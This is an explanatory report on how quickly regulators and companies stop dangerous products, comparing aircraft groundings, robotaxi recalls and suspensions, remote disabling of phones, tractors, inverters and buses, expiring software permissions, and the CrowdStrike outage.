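On 5 January 2024, a door plug, a panel that fills an unused exit, blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737-9 as it climbed away from Portland, Oregon. The plug had been installed improperly, according to the aviation magazine FLYING. The aircraft returned to the airport, and no one was seriously injured. The FAA ordered airlines to ground about 171 similar aircraft on 6 January, less than a day after the accident. It approved an inspection procedure on 24 January, and airlines began returning the aircraft to service within days.

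A missing section of fuselage leaves little doubt that something is wrong, and inspectors could look for the same fault on other aircraft. Neither was true of the 737 MAX's software. The order came quickly after the accident, but the fault had gone unnoticed since the Alaska aircraft left the factory about two months earlier. Strictly, detection time should be measured from when a product becomes dangerous, which was before the first accident in all three cases. The table below measures it from the first known event, which is easier to date.

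| Aircraft | Detection | Decision | Execution | Time out of service |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A320 family, 2025 | About 4 weeks | Probably a day or so | About 32 hours to the EU deadline | Hours for most affected aircraft, days for some |
| 737 MAX, 2018–2019 | 132 days, to the second crash | 3 days in the US | Within about a day | 20 months in the US |
| 737-9, 2024 | Almost immediate | Less than a day | Within about a day | About 3 weeks |

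The 132 days for the MAX could just as reasonably count as decision time. Boeing and the FAA learned soon after the Lion Air crash that one faulty sensor could push the nose down repeatedly, and they chose to issue instructions to crews instead of grounding the aircraft. On that reading, detection took about a week and the decision to ground took more than four months.

Airbus and EASA acted on a suspicion, whereas the FAA had waited for data in 2019. Industry executives told Reuters that the MAX crisis had changed how the industry responds to such alerts, which is plausible. But the A320 decision was also much less disruptive. Airbus could offer airlines a fix that took a few hours when it told them to stop flying, and a false alarm would have disrupted one weekend. Grounding the MAX meant stopping the aircraft for an unknown period with no fix ready. The regulators who grounded it before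 the FAA faced that uncertainty too, but their countries did not have to worry about Boeing's factories. We therefore can't tell from these two cases how much of the difference came from better habits and how much from having a quick fix available.

All three cases are well known because authorities stopped a large fleet. They aren't evidence of how often a dangerous fault leads to a grounding, since they exclude faults that nobody noticed or that regulators tolerated. They also aren't evidence of typical compliance with ordinary directives, which often allow weeks or months and attract no press coverage. It's unclear how much harm the A320 order prevented, because the NTSB had not settled the cause of the JetBlue incident when it published its record, and the software was only a possible contributing factor.

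### Why nearly every airline complied

Authorities know who has the aircraft. FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus SAS Airplanes* (2026) estimates that the A320 order covered 2,007 aircraft on the US register, of which about 550 might need work. The agency sent the directive to all known US owners and operators, and under its text the order bound each of them on the day they received it. But FLYING gives a deadline of 12:01 a.m. on Sunday 30 November, and airlines seem to have worked to that later deadline. For anyone the FAA had missed, the directive took effect in January, after publication in the government's official journal.

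Five airlines with their own maintenance departments could complete almost all the US work, whereas car makers have to persuade millions of owners to act. According to FLYING, American had 209 affected aircraft, JetBlue 150, Frontier 144, Delta about 50 and United six. The total, about 560, is slightly more than the FAA's estimate for the whole country.

The order was also compulsory. EU rules forbid operating an aircraft in breach of an applicable directive unless an authority grants an exemption. The FAA adopted the instructions of EASA, which had approved the design, under an agreement between the two authorities, so they became binding in the United States on the same day. An airline that ignored the order would risk its licence to operate.

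Advice from a maker has much less force. In May 2020, Boeing sent operators of MD-80 series aircraft a bulletin recommending a pre-flight check for jammed elevators. According to the NTSB's *Jammed Flight Control and Failure to Implement Preflight Procedure*, Everts Air Cargo never downloaded the bulletin, and the first officer inspecting one of its aircraft didn't know about the new check and missed the jam before a crash. This happened even though the bulletin went to a small group of professional operators with an obvious interest in safety.

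Compulsory orders also depend on regulators being willing to enforce them. A Senate Commerce Committee investigation found that the FAA had repeatedly let Southwest Airlines fly dozens of aircraft whose airworthiness was unknown for several years. Airlines had little reason to evade the three famous groundings, when passengers, journalists and regulators were all watching. The Southwest case gives reason to doubt that airlines would comply as fully with an obscure and expensive order.

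Finally, an aircraft on the ground is already safely stopped. Hepher and colleagues reported that about 3,000 A320-family aircraft were in the air shortly after Airbus announced the alert. A command switching off their flight computers then would have been far more dangerous than the fault. The directive required nothing of aircraft in flight. Airliners land several times a day, often where there are mechanics, so authorities only have to prevent the next take-off. EASA even allowed up to three flights without passengers to move an unmodified aircraft for repair. Passengers bore much of the immediate disruption. *Even the Pope couldn't avoid the Airbus software fix* (McAvoy, 2025) reports that All Nippon Airways cancelled 65 domestic flights on the Saturday. Avianca stopped selling tickets for travel before 8 December.

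## Robotaxi fleets: when one operator controls every vehicle

Five airlines could do nearly all the US work on the A320, but a robotaxi company needs even less cooperation because it owns the driverless cars, runs the taxi service and sends the cars their software. Amazon's robotaxi company, Zoox, recalled its 105 cars in July 2026 after one drove into heavy smoke at the scene of a fire. According to its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026), Zoox had no owners or dealers to notify because it "solely owns, operates, and directly controls" the fleet. On 15 July, 25 days after the incident, Zoox updated the software in every car in use on public roads.

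Such a company also knows what software each car is running, which Airbus did not know about its aircraft. But the company still has to notice the danger and decide to act, and when it does, its cars may stop in the middle of a street.

### Cruise: 22 days from collision to suspension

On 2 October 2023, a driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car ran over her and stopped. According to Fortune (2024), its software then misclassified the accident as a side-impact collision and began to pull over with the woman trapped underneath. The car dragged her about 20 feet, severely injuring her. It would have done less harm by staying where it was, though pulling over normally gets a car out of the way of traffic.

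An investigation by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise (2024) filed with California's Public Utilities Commission, found that Cruise's leaders and more than 100 employees knew about the dragging by the next morning. Some of those employees briefed officials that day. The staff planned to play officials a 45-second video and answer questions about it. They didn't mention the dragging aloud, and internet problems probably kept officials in three of the meetings from seeing the video properly.

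One of those meetings was with California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues permits for driverless cars. The DMV later said that Cruise had shown it video of only part of the accident, and that the department had learned of the dragging from another government agency. Quinn Emanuel concluded that Cruise had played the full video or tried to, but a forensic review couldn't establish which version Cruise showed the DMV.

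Several public bodies had the full video on 3 October, but the one that could suspend Cruise's permits apparently did not. By Cruise employees' account, San Francisco's police, fire and transport departments watched it that day and discussed the dragging. NHTSA also received a copy that day. But Cruise's written report to NHTSA that afternoon left out the dragging, and a second report ten days after the crash did not correct the omission, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*. Cruise agreed in 2024 to pay a $500,000 criminal fine.

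Quinn Emanuel's account has limits. The firm's clients were Cruise and General Motors, and it did not interview the regulators. The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith (2024) pointed out that the account contains nothing about General Motors' internal discussions and very little about Cruise's dealings with its parent company.

The California DMV suspended Cruise's permits for driverless service and driverless testing on 24 October, effective immediately and with no end date. Its *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) lists unsafe vehicles and misrepresented safety information among the grounds. Cruise could still test cars with a safety driver. Two days after the suspension, Cruise halted its driverless cars nationwide. In November, with its driverless service already stopped, it recalled 950 vehicles to change how their software responded after a crash.

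The footage Cruise left out can directly explain at most ten days of the 22-day delay. According to the DMV's suspension order, the department received the full footage on 13 October and took another 11 days to act. It's also unclear whether a more candid company would have lost its permits sooner, because the DMV would then have had no misrepresentation to cite.

Cruise knew the important facts within hours and could have parked every car that morning without the DMV's permission. The remaining three weeks went to deciding whether to stop. Central control gave Cruise the means to stop quickly, but Cruise also had a business reason to keep going and was the regulator's main source of information.

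### Waymo restricts its cars in a day but takes weeks to update them

Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving car company, has filed the most useful series of robotaxi recalls. On 11 December 2023, one of its cars in Phoenix hit a pickup truck that a tow truck was pulling backwards at an angle. Several minutes later, a second Waymo hit the same pickup. Nobody was hurt. Waymo's software could mispredict how a vehicle towed in that position would move, and every car running it had the same weakness.

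The date of a robotaxi recall is a poor guide to when the danger ended, because the operator may have updated every car before filing. Waymo updated all 444 affected cars between 20 December and 12 January but filed the recall on 16 February, according to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024). After a car hit a utility pole in May 2024, Waymo installed new software and maps on all 672 cars by 6 June and filed *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024) four days later. In a third case, involving collisions with gates and chains, Waymo filed the recall more than four months after the last car got the update (Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025)).

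These updates took between one and seven weeks to reach every car, although Waymo was connected to all of them. The company releases software in stages. If it updated the whole fleet at once, a new fault could appear in every car at the same time.

That risk is real, because one of Waymo's own updates caused the fault behind its next recall. A release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicted other road users' behaviour. Some cars then stopped for a school bus but drove on while children might still be crossing, because the software wrongly calculated that the car was in the bus's way. The first known case was on 22 September. Waymo decided on 30 October to issue a special update, which reached all 3,067 cars between 5 and 17 November, according to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The cars had not behaved this way before the August release, so a rollback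 might have helped sooner, though it would also have undone that release's other changes. The filing does not mention a rollback. NHTSA later began to question whether this recall was effective.

Restricting where the cars may drive is much faster. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car detected flood water on a road with a 40 mph speed limit, slowed down and drove in anyway. The same day, Waymo barred all 3,791 of its driverless cars from faster roads at times and places with a higher risk of flooding. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the company did this with weather-related controls and map changes, and did not yet have a final remedy.

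On 20 May, with the restriction in place, another empty Waymo got stuck on a flooded street in Atlanta, and the company suspended service in five southern cities. The Next Web's *Waymo's robotaxis keep driving into floods* describes this as the failure of a software patch less than two weeks old. But the filing and NHTSA's *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026) date the interim restriction to 20 April, a month before the incident. NHTSA's letter is dated 11 May, which may explain the discrepancy. It's unclear whether the restriction failed in Atlanta or didn't apply to that street, since it covered only faster roads.

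Waymo also took its cars off freeways because of a different fault, before it had a repair. Six cars had driven past closure signs into freeway construction zones in Phoenix, one on 11 April and five on 19 April. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had made some operational changes. Then, on 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between traffic cones into closed lanes. Waymo imposed new restrictions on 19 May and decided on a recall on 8 June, according to its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). The update started going out on 16 June.

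The dates below come from the filings and from NHTSA's letters acknowledging them.

| Fault | Cars | First known event | Restriction or update, first car to last | Reported to NHTSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Towed vehicles | 444 | 11 Dec 2023 | Update, 20 Dec 2023 to 12 Jan 2024 | 16 Feb 2024 |
| Poles | 672 | 21 May 2024 | Update, 29 May to 6 June 2024 | 10 June 2024 |
| Gates and chains | 1,212 | 4 Dec 2022 | Update, 7 Nov to 26 Dec 2024 | 12 May 2025 |
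| School buses | 3,067 | 22 Sept 2025 | Update, 5 to 17 Nov 2025 | 10 Dec 2025 |
| Flooded roads | 3,791 | 20 Apr 2026 | Restriction, 20 Apr 2026 | 1 May 2026 |
| Freeway construction | 3,871 | 11 Apr 2026 | Restriction from 19 May, update 16 to 29 June 2026 | 12 June 2026 |

For every update in the table, Waymo reports that it reached all the affected cars. Tesla has to update cars that other people own, and two years after its Autopilot recall, 1.2% of the affected cars still lacked the update. Waymo's figures are self-reported, but it has no exported, scrapped or resold cars to complicate the count. Owning the fleet seems to let Waymo update the last few per cent of cars that other makers struggle to reach.

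### Freeway driving, withdrawn twice

The construction-zone update reached every car but did not solve the problem. Waymo began to resume freeway operations on 25 June, four days before the last car had the new software. According to press reports, freeway rides returned in late July, so the first cars back on freeways may have carried no paying passengers.

*Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that Waymo's cars had eight more closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November 2026, and three more on 9 November. None caused a collision or injury. On 5 November, three cars entered a construction closure near Burlingame. The next day, another tried to pass police cars that were holding back traffic on a San Francisco freeway, and briefly drove onto the shoulder.

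The DMV banned Waymo's driverless cars from California freeways, effective 11 November. Its spokesperson cited repeated entries into construction zones "despite a prior restriction and corrective actions" after the May incidents (Popa, 2026, *California bans Waymo from freeways after work zone incursions*). By 17 November, when the ban became public, Waymo had stopped freeway rides in its other markets too. It then recalled all 4,488 of its driverless cars, and for now the remedy is to keep them off freeways.

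Waymo had updated every car by the end of June, so any remaining danger came from cars with the update. There were 13 incidents in the spring and 11 in the autumn, but without the freeway mileage for each period, these counts can't show how much the update helped.

The DMV acted within six days of the Burlingame incident, compared with 22 days for Cruise. It already had evidence from the May incidents, and it was ordering a much smaller stop, which let Waymo keep providing more than half a million rides a week on other streets.

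A complete shutdown might also have led to more injuries overall, if Waymo's safety figures are right and its passengers switched to ordinary cars. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reports the company's claim that its cars have had 82% fewer injury-causing crashes than comparable human drivers over more than 270 million miles. But Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, told Sataua that the software and cars change constantly, which makes it hard to draw firm conclusions from past miles. The average is also little help in judging the risk from a specific fault, such as driving into closed lanes where people are working.

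### San Francisco's blackout

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about 30% of San Francisco and knocked out many traffic lights. Waymo had designed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes asked a remote worker to confirm that it was safe to proceed. The blackout produced far more of these requests than usual. The requests piled up, and cars waited at junctions and in traffic lanes for an answer, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*.

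Such a queue can grow quickly. Suppose 20 remote workers each need 30 seconds to answer a request, so together they answer 40 a minute. If the cars send 30 requests a minute, the workers can keep up. If a blackout raises that to 60, the queue grows by 20 a minute. After half an hour, 600 cars are waiting, and the last in line will wait another 15 minutes. The size of the fleet limits the queue, but by the time the queue nears that limit, much of the fleet is stopped in the road.

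Each car followed a cautious rule that had worked in smaller outages. The rule depended on few cars needing help at the same time, but a blackout affects many cars at once.

The county transportation authority, SFCTA, wrote in its summary of a March 2026 hearing on the blackout that "over 1500 Waymo robotaxis stalled". This is more likely a count of stalls than of vehicles, with some cars stalling more than once. In its school-bus filing ten days before the blackout, Waymo counted only 3,067 driverless cars nationwide, including those in several other cities, so about half the national fleet would have had to stall in San Francisco. In its own account, Waymo gives no number of stalls but says its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day.

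In at least 63 cases, someone had to retrieve a car manually, and San Francisco's emergency workers moved at least two. SFCTA also reports that Waymo cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one that had caused the blackout. None of these stationary cars had reached a safe stopping state.

Philip Koopman, a Carnegie Mellon University engineer who studies automated vehicle safety, told Reuters that regulators would be neglecting their duty if they didn't respond by demanding proof that robotaxis could handle an earthquake. An earthquake could cut power and mobile connections at the same time, while many more ambulances than usual needed the roads.

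In response to the general criticism, Waymo said it had introduced the confirmation requests out of caution in its early days and was now adapting them to a larger fleet. It said it would give the cars information about power cuts, so that they could cross dark junctions more decisively, and would revise its emergency procedures. These changes should reduce the number of requests in another blackout, but they address Koopman's criticism less well, because an earthquake could confuse the cars in ways unrelated to traffic lights. At the hearing, Waymo declined to disclose how many remote workers it had for each car, how long stalled cars had blocked traffic or when it would have more capacity.

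### Baidu's outage in Wuhan

On 31 March 2026, more than 100 robotaxis belonging to the Chinese company Baidu froze in Wuhan. Some passengers remained inside for up to two hours.

In San Francisco, cars got stuck as they reached dark traffic signals and waited for help. In Wuhan, many cars froze at once, which suggests that something they all depended on failed, such as a network connection or a central computer. But a fault in every car's onboard software could look much the same from the street. The difference matters to anyone designing a way to stop a fleet. If cars halt whenever they lose contact, the operator can easily stop them all, but a broken connection can also stop them by accident. If they keep driving, an outage is less disruptive, but a command to stop may never reach them.

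Chinese authorities later froze robotaxi permits, a step that, like a ban on sales, does not by itself stop the cars already running.

### Planned stops and accidental ones

The San Francisco and Wuhan outages are imperfect evidence about deliberate shutdowns, because nobody chose when they began and the cars stopped wherever they were. An operator that decides to halt its service can refuse new bookings, let passengers finish their trips and send the cars back to a depot. Waymo did something similar later in the San Francisco blackout, when it paused its service, directed its cars to pull over and park, and returned them to depots in waves. This is the most relevant part of the episode but the least well documented, because Waymo's account includes no times for these steps.

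Pausing a robotaxi service stops new rides, but even a planned pause can leave cars stuck in bad places, and somebody then has to move them. Waymo tracked a storm approaching the Bay Area on 18 November 2026, reduced its fleet in advance and paused the service at about 11 a.m., according to The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026*. One car still blocked a flooded junction in San Francisco, and another broke down elsewhere in the city. *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (Campbell, 2026) reported that several cars had caused traffic jams.

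A deliberate stop could also go worse than these outages. The operator might need it during a cyberattack or a network failure, when commands don't reach the cars. The fault that prompts the stop could also be in the software that pulls the car over. Cruise's car dragged a pedestrian while pulling over, and the Waymo that hit a utility pole in 2024 was pulling over too. Ordering a whole fleet to pull over at once would trigger such a fault far more often than normal driving does.

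The freeway withdrawals avoided most of these dangers because the cars only had to take other routes. They are better evidence that an operator can quickly remove one function than that it can safely stop thousands of moving cars.

California has since tried to speed up local stops. Under its new rules, emergency officials can close an area to driverless cars, and any already inside must leave, according to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*. California Insider's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited* reports that companies must answer emergency officials' calls within 30 seconds and direct their cars out of the area within two minutes. City officials told the blackout hearing that Waymo had once taken almost an hour to respond. The new limits address that delay, but a car that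 someone must retrieve by hand may be unable to leave even if the order arrives immediately.

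## Switching off products that customers own

Waymo and Zoox own their cars, so they can park them without asking a customer. A company that sells phones or tractors may have only a network connection to them after the sale, which it can sometimes use to disable the product against the wishes of whoever has it. Tesla's remote recalls left the cars working, but an update that disables a phone gives its owner a strong reason to avoid installing it.

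### The Galaxy Note 7 recall

Samsung began selling the Galaxy Note 7 in August 2016, and owners soon reported batteries that smoked or caught fire. On 2 September the company announced a recall of the 2.5 million phones it had shipped (Pressman, *T-Mobile Starts Sending Out Killer Update for Samsung Galaxy Note 7*, 2016). Some of the replacement phones had battery problems too, and on 11 October Samsung discontinued the phone. Two days later the US Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) widened the American recall to about 1.9 million phones (CPSC, *Samsung Expands Recall of Galaxy Note7 Smartphones Based on Additional Incidents*, 2016).

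Owners could exchange the phone or get a refund, with a credit of up to $100. Weiss (2016) reported in *Samsung: Some 85% of Note7 Phones Have Been Returned Under Recall* that owners had returned about 85% of the phones by early November, and that Samsung was releasing an update that limited charging to 60% of battery capacity. On 9 December, Samsung put the US return rate at more than 93% and announced another update, which would stop the remaining phones from charging and from working as mobile devices. It planned to begin on 19 December and finish within 30 days.

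Samsung had therefore recovered the great majority of the phones before it disabled any in the United States. Carmakers usually bring in a smaller share of the cars they recall, even fairly new ones, but they rarely offer refunds.

On 24 January 2017, the CPSC's chairman gave a US response rate of 97% "and counting" and contrasted it with the "frustratingly and dangerously low" rates in many other recalls (Kaye, 2017, *Statement from Chairman Elliot F. Kaye*). Worldwide, owners had returned more than 96% of 3 million phones by 23 January, according to Samsung's *Our safety promise*. If the US rates apply to all 1.9 million US phones, the number outstanding fell from at most 133,000 in early December to about 57,000 in late January. Fewer were probably still in use, because a disabled phone in a drawer counts as unreturned.

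It's hard to tell how much the disabling update increased returns. If the 85% in early November was also a US figure, owners returned just over half of the outstanding phones in the five weeks before Samsung announced the update, and 57% of the rest in the six and a half weeks afterwards. On those figures, returns did not speed up, but they might have slowed without the update, since the last holdouts are usually the hardest to persuade.

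South Korea offers a rough comparison. *Samsung tightens Note 7 battery restrictions here* (Lee, 2017) reports that Samsung limited charging there to 15% in January 2017 instead of stopping it. According to SamMobile, Samsung had recovered almost 97% of the South Korean phones by March, and only then announced that it would stop them from charging altogether. Samsung could evidently recover about 97% of the phones without a complete shutdown, though it had enough time and the phones were already close to useless.

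### How a mobile carrier can block the switch

Samsung relied on US mobile carriers to send the update to their customers' phones. Verizon at first refused, arguing that customers with no other phone would be in greater danger without one. MacRumors (2016) reported that within a week Verizon agreed to send the update, but delayed it until 5 January so that customers could reach relatives and emergency services over the holidays. T-Mobile scheduled the update for 27 December, AT&T for 5 January and Sprint for 8 January.

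Verizon changed its mind and started on the same day as AT&T, so its refusal caused little delay. If Verizon had kept refusing, Samsung would have needed another way to reach those phones. An intermediary can block a control channel even when the maker and the regulator both want to use it, and it has its own interests. Verizon, for example, would have had to deal with any customer who couldn't call an ambulance. A cloud company that runs an AI developer's model for its own customers could be in a similar position.

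Verizon also had a point about safety, since a phone that can't call for help is not in a safe stopping state if it is its owner's only phone. But leaving on a phone that may catch fire is also unsafe, and by December owners had had about three months to exchange it.

The update did not reach everyone. *Thousands of Verizon Customers Won't Turn in Samsung Galaxy Note 7 Phones* (Pressman, 2017) reports that on 17 January, Verizon said "thousands" of its customers were still using the Note 7. The article compares them with Verizon's 114 million subscribers but doesn't give the number of Note 7s on its network, which would be a more useful comparison. It also doesn't explain how these customers avoided the update. Verizon's next step was to route all their outgoing calls to customer service, except emergency calls to 911. The company also said it might bill them for the full price of the phone,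 since they had already received refunds.

Rerouting calls dealt with Verizon's original worry better than the update did, because it left emergency calls working. The carrier could also do it within its own network, without changing anything on the phone. Two months earlier, New Zealand's carriers had taken a blunter approach, barring the Note 7 from every mobile network in the country from 18 November, according to the New Zealand Telecommunications Forum's *Samsung Note 7 Blacklisted by Telecommunications Industry* (2016).

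Blocking a phone from the network removes most of the reason to keep it, but the owner can still charge the battery. Samsung's update stopped the battery from charging, but Android Central's *Verizon rolls out Note 7 update that stops phone from charging* reports that an updated phone would still run while plugged in. Together, the carriers and Samsung could limit use of the phone more than either could alone.

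### Locked tractors, solar inverters and a bus in a mine

Anyone can calculate the Note 7's return rate by dividing the number of phones returned by the number sold, but reports of remote disablement seldom give the equivalent of either number. Many makers of farm machinery can remotely disable stolen vehicles, and theft is common, but routine attempts rarely make international news. The cases below therefore don't show how often such attempts succeed.

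Fylyppov and Lister report in CNN's *Russians plunder $5M farm vehicles from Ukraine* that Russian troops took 27 farm machines, worth nearly $5 million, from a John Deere dealer in occupied Melitopol, Ukraine, in spring 2022. The troops moved some of the machines more than 700 miles to Chechnya, where the combine harvesters wouldn't start because someone had locked them remotely. The machines' GPS showed where they had gone.

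CNN's account of the lock came from one unnamed contact in Melitopol. The German broadcaster DW adds some support, reporting that Väderstad, a Swedish manufacturer whose machines were also stolen, commented on the dealer's Facebook posts that the machines had been locked remotely. It's still unclear how many of the 27 machines had such a lock, and The Drive pointed out that the reports do not identify who activated it.

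The lock did not return the machines to the dealer, and it may not have kept them disabled. CNN's contact believed that the thieves had found consultants to help them bypass it, and that they could sell the harvesters for parts even if that failed. A bypass was plausible, since DW notes that some American farmers had used pirated Ukrainian versions of John Deere's software to get around the company's repair limits. Someone who physically has a machine can keep trying for months, whereas a phone owner who is offered a cheap replacement will probably give up.

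The case of Deye, a Chinese manufacturer of solar inverters, is less clear because the company denies disabling anything remotely. An inverter converts the direct current from solar panels into the alternating current that a house uses. In November 2024, some inverters in the United States stopped working and displayed a message on their screens. Deye says its inverters regularly check whether they are authorised, and that a failed check triggers the message without human involvement. It also says its contracts forbid distributors to sell inverters in the United States without US safety certification, according to heise online's *Photovoltaics*.

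Deye said "a few" inverters were affected, all in the United States. BornCity's *Deye deactivates solar inverters in USA, UK and Pakistan* describes a wider problem, but neither gives a count. Sol-Ark, an American company that sells inverters containing Deye's hardware and software, said it had no control over what Deye did. It offered owners equivalent inverters at a reduced price until the end of the year, so they would have to pay again, whereas Note 7 owners got their money back.

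BornCity also reports that inverters with no internet connection kept working. If so, the check did not require regular contact with Deye, and owners who had disconnected their inverters in advance would have escaped the shutdown.

In 2025 Ruter, Oslo's public transport operator, checked two electric buses for a remote control channel, although nobody was known to have misused one. It tested the buses inside a mountain to block outside signals. One was a new bus from the Chinese maker Yutong and the other a three-year-old bus from the Dutch maker VDL. Only the Yutong bus could receive over-the-air updates, and its maker had access to the control system for the battery and power supply through a Romanian SIM card, according to Ruter's *We have conducted a comprehensive safety test of electric buses*.

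Ruter, which had more than 100 Yutong buses according to the Associated Press, examined one closely and concluded that Yutong could in theory stop it or make it unusable. Ruter did not find that anyone could drive the bus remotely, and the cameras had no internet connection. According to EconoTimes' *Yutong Overseas Bus Sales Rise 22.49% as Buyers Review Security*, Yutong says remote intervention is technically impossible, and nobody has reported an actual shutdown.

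The test was more informative about defence. All communication with the bus's critical functions went through a single connection, so Ruter could easily isolate those functions. It could also delay incoming signals and inspect updates before they reached the bus. Ruter began to introduce both measures, and warned that later buses with more driver assistance and more closely linked systems would be harder to secure.

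Isolating a product is harder if it has a second connection that the owner doesn't know about. Reuters, citing two unnamed people, reported that US experts had found that some Chinese solar inverters contained undocumented communication devices, which could let signals bypass a firewall. Reuters couldn't determine how many inverters the experts had examined.

### Permission that runs out

All these methods can fail if a signal doesn't get through. A maker can avoid that problem by designing the product to stop unless someone renews its permission to run.

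An accident in December 2018 showed how much disruption an expiry date in software can cause. The Swedish company Ericsson had supplied mobile operators with network software that contained a security certificate, a digital credential with an expiry date. When the certificate expired at 04:30 on 6 December, the software failed. According to *O2 network outage* (2019), by the UK communications regulator Ofcom, the outage affected all 25 million direct customers of the British operator O2, which took almost 23 hours to restore service fully.

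O2's incident team was at work within 20 minutes, but it took about 12 hours to find a fix that worked. Ericsson had written the certificate into the program itself, and nobody had told O2 that this was a risk. The regulator found that O2 had taken all appropriate steps and that its testing could not reasonably have caught the fault.

SoftBank in Japan also lost service, and the outages affected tens of millions of the two operators' subscribers, according to iTnews' *Expired Ericsson cert causes UK and Japan mega outages*. Tech Monitor (2018) reported disruption at companies in an estimated 11 countries. The certificate's expiry cut service more abruptly than any deliberate shutdown described above, though nobody intended it as an off switch. Ericsson didn't have to send a command or know where the software was running, and no intermediary could refuse.

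A deliberate version would have two settings, how long each permission lasts (T) and the interval between renewals (r). When the maker decides to stop the units, each will have last renewed its permission at most r earlier, so it will stop between T − r and T after the decision. If the renewal service breaks down by accident, the first units will also stop after T − r. The table gives invented examples.

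| Permission lasts | Renewal | Time for a deliberate stop | Longest breakdown before units start to stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | Every 10 minutes | 50 to 60 minutes | 50 minutes |
| 12 hours | Hourly | 11 to 12 hours | 11 hours |
| 30 days | Daily | 29 to 30 days | 29 days |

Short permissions make deliberate stops faster but accidental ones more likely, and renewing them more often changes this only slightly. If a renewal service took as long to repair as O2's network did, 12-hour permissions would leave every unit out of action for more than ten hours. Thirty-day permissions would outlast the breakdown, but a dangerous product could run for a month after its maker decided to stop it.

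Expiring permission would address several of the failures above. A Note 7 whose owner avoided the update would eventually have stopped working, as would an inverter with no internet connection or a bus behind a firewall. The design still depends on the product enforcing its own expiry date. Someone with full access to the machine might change its clock or remove the check, much as the thieves in Chechnya were reportedly trying to bypass the harvesters' lock.

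A bus shouldn't lose power on a motorway because its permission to run has expired. The designer could make the check apply only when someone starts the bus, as the A320 order applied to an aircraft's next flight, but the bus could then finish its current journey after its permission had expired.

### The objection that makers could coerce owners

A company that can disable a dangerous product can also disable one to win a commercial dispute, and a government can order it to do so for political reasons. In its coverage of John Deere, DW reports the worry that a maker could disable its vehicles for any reason. This power is greater when a product needs permission that expires unless renewed, because whoever issues the renewals can threaten to withhold them and the owner can't escape by disconnecting the product.

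The Deye inverter case partly supports the objection. EG4 Electronics and Luxpowertek (2024) noted that the on-screen messages referred to exclusivity agreements, which suggests a dispute over who could sell the inverters and where. Both companies make competing inverters, so they had an interest in describing the shutdown that way. But even by Deye's account, households lost the use of their inverters because of how someone else had sold them.

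Governments have similar concerns about foreign manufacturers. *Vehicles with OTA Capabilities* (2026), a commentary from RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, treats vehicles with remote updates as a possible national security risk. According to the industry group SunSpec, the US Federal Communications Commission has added foreign-produced inverters to its Covered List of equipment it considers a security risk.

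Software makers reply that their restrictions protect products from hackers and keep users' data safe. That is a fair reason to limit who can change the software, but it doesn't answer the objection that the maker itself might abuse its control. Deye gave a more relevant reply, that uncertified inverters could be a significant safety risk, and a faulty one might endanger people who never agreed to it. But Deye was judging that risk while also having a commercial interest in where its products went.

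A more persuasive reply would need conditions like those of the Note 7 recall. A public regulator had ordered or agreed to the recall, the fires endangered bystanders as well as owners, and owners had weeks of warning and could get a full refund. Samsung had little to gain commercially from disabling phones it had already paid to take back. These conditions make abuse less likely, but the technology doesn't enforce them, and Samsung could technically have sent the same update without a regulator's involvement or a refund.

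Owners can also try to limit the maker's power through contracts or by buying elsewhere. Movia, a Danish public transport company, commissioned a review from the consultancy EY, which found no documented reason to consider Chinese buses a greater cybersecurity risk than others. EY relied on questionnaires and documents and didn't test any buses. Movia said it would seek clearer contract terms on remote access and updates. *Norske forskere kørte en kinesisk elbus ind i en nedlagt mine* (Hemmer-Hansen, 2026) reports that Movia planned to tighten security. Movia had earlier estimated that choosing European-made electric buses instead would cost an extra 13 to 26 million kroner a year.

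Ruter's firewall is a stronger protection because it doesn't depend on Yutong keeping a promise. But it would obstruct a justified shutdown just as effectively. If Yutong discovered that its batteries could catch fire and sent a command to stop them charging, the command wouldn't take effect until Ruter had inspected it.

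## Measurements of how long faulty and malicious software survives

Unlike Ruter, customers of the American cybersecurity company CrowdStrike could hold back only some of its updates in July 2024. They could stay one or two versions behind on its Falcon sensor, a program that watches a computer for signs of an intrusion, but they couldn't hold back the small configuration files CrowdStrike sent to help it recognise new threats. One of those files crashed millions of Windows computers that month.

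### CrowdStrike's faulty file

CrowdStrike released the file at 04:09 UTC on 19 July and withdrew it at 05:27, 78 minutes later, according to its *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024). The sensor expected 20 input fields and the file supplied 21, so the sensor tried to read memory it shouldn't have. Part of the sensor runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, where such an error can crash the whole computer. CrowdStrike's automatic check for bad files missed the error because the check also had a bug.

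Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that the file affected 8.5 million Windows devices, less than 1% of all Windows machines. That averages about 109,000 devices for each minute the file was available.

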